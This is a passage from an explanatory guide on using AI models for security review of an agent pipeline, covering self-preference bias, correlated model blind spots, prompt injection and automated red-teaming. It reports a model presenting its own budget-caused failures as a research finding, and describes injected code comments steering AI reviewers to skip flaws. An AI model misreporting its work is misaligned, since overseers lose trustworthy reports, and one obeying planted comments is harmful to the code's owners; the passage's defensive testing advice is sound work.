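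The different measures probably explain much of the gap. Adamov and colleagues gave credit when any generated threat described a known flaw or the condition that made it exploitable, and they didn't penalise irrelevant threats. Deliberately insecure practice applications tend to contain well-known kinds of flaw, and they may have been in the model's training data, though the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk. An expert's list for a biometric login system is likely to include threats that depend on the system's particular purpose. On this evidence, a model is a good source of common threats for the shop's first list, but is less likely to identify the risk that a delivery note can influence a refund.

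### Why a model shouldn't mark its own work

Models tend to rate their own output more highly than it deserves, a bias called self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability doesn't reduce this bias and can make it worse, so a team can't assume that upgrading its model will solve the problem.

Even the leading models' work still needs to be checked by someone else. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

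*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error from an earlier round of these tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a teardown, a model running the shop's load test could make the same mistake by setting a low budget, seeing jobs stop early and concluding that the pipeline's limits work.

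These tests covered research and design work, not security review, but they fit a pattern from the earlier round. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models in that round did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding, but poorly when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret the results. The shop could reasonably ask a model to write the script that pauses a worker between reading and paying, and have a person interpret the result.

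### Why copies of one model aren't independent

Even a model that isn't biased toward its own work can miss the same flaw in every review. Running several copies, or assigning them different roles, reduces random variation, but the copies still have the same training.

Adamov and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether two configurations of ThreMoLIA miss flaws independently. Of the banking application's 63 flaws, ThreMoLIA missed 9 with one set of documents and 11 with another. If the misses were independent, both configurations would have missed about 1.6 of the same flaws (9 × 11 ÷ 63). When the researchers merged the results, 5 flaws were still missing. The model's training may not explain the whole difference, because some of those flaws may be hard for any reviewer to find.

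This also makes the overlap estimate misleading. The two configurations covered 54 and 52 flaws, with 48 in common, which gives an estimated total of 54 × 52 ÷ 48 = 58.5. The merged list contained 58, so a team using the estimate would have concluded that it had found nearly all the flaws.

Using a model from another developer should help, but it may not be enough. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool in which AI agents build attack trees and a panel of AI raters scores them. Its developers compared the panel with a judge from a different model family, and the two agreed to within one level on 97.6% of ratings. This agreement doesn't show that either is right, and the developers acknowledge that the comparison could miss blind spots common to both families. They rely on human experts for the final check.

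A related weakness of Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's study is that GPT-5.5 judged every model's findings, including its own, and the researchers didn't measure whether it favoured its own.

### When the code talks back to the reviewer

An AI reviewer is an agent that reads text from outside, so it belongs in the table of trust boundaries. Code comments, documentation, tool descriptions and logs can contain text that an attacker wrote. For example, a comment in a downloaded package might state that a security team has approved the function below it. A traditional scanner ignores the comment, but it may lead a model to skip the function.

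Mandiant reports that the criminal group UNC6780 has already used prompt injection to manipulate AI security scanners and coding assistants. This was one of more than half a dozen methods the group used to exploit AI tools and the open-source software ecosystem.

A team can test its reviewer on a file with a known flaw. It runs the review several times on the original file, then several times after adding a harmless comment saying that someone has already checked the code. If the reviewer reports the flaw less often with the comment, text in the code can steer it. A second review with comments removed helps only partly, because comments sometimes contain information the reviewer needs.

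It is safer to limit what a misled AI reviewer can do. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's agents could only find and read files, so an injected instruction could have spoiled a report but couldn't have changed the code. The shop's AI reviewer also shouldn't have access to live passwords or be able to close findings. The same limits should apply to a model that summarises the teardown's records, because those records contain the attack emails that worked.

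### What an automated attacker leaves to people

Models can also write attacks and score the replies, as they do in Microsoft's testing tool PyRIT. The Cloud Security Alliance evaluated how well PyRIT supports the alliance's guide to testing agents. It gave PyRIT over 95% for core tasks such as sending prompts, scoring and logging, but 40% for checking what an agent system actually does. These percentages summarise a list of features, so they show where PyRIT has gaps but don't measure how many flaws it would find.

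PyRIT had no support for tracking an agent's internal state or for testing several agents together. It therefore can't show whether an agent saved a false claim to memory or used it in the next job. It only partly supports tests of tool misuse, because it reads what a model writes about a tool but doesn't observe the call.

PyRIT also needs a skilled person to run it. Many models refuse to write attacks, and the quality of the attacks and scores depends on which models the user chooses. The evaluation describes PyRIT as a way for human testers to do more, not as a replacement for them.

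### Combining reviewers

None of these studies had builders, outsiders and AI models review the same agent pipeline for the same number of hours. Mollaeefar and colleagues compared AI tools with people on design review, but not on reviewing code or running agents. The shop therefore can't know whether a consultant would find more in a week than another developer working with a model. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also leave open whether chaining models with different strengths works better than using one.

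The evidence supports having builders and outsiders work separately first and then together. For the five-person teardown, the shop could use two of the pipeline's developers, two developers from another team and the employee who knows refunds best. They would begin with the premortem, writing their answers alone. The builders and the outsiders would then make separate lists of trust boundaries, and the builders would explain the hidden parts only after both lists were finished. An outside firm makes more sense when the pipeline can move large sums or when nobody else in the company is far enough from the design.

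AI review can supplement this work at little cost. The team can run two models, one from the family that wrote its code and one from a different developer, on every change and on the whole codebase before the teardown. People should list their own findings before reading the models', so that a confidently worded report doesn't narrow their search. Each finding, whether from a person or a model, then needs a test whose result appears in a log or database.

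The shop can also test its AI reviewers on bugs it has already fixed, as Airbnb did. It gives each model the code from just before a fix, without the bug report, and asks for a review. Five old bugs are too few to rank models, but if a model misses all three that involved duplicate payments, the shop knows to have a person check for those.
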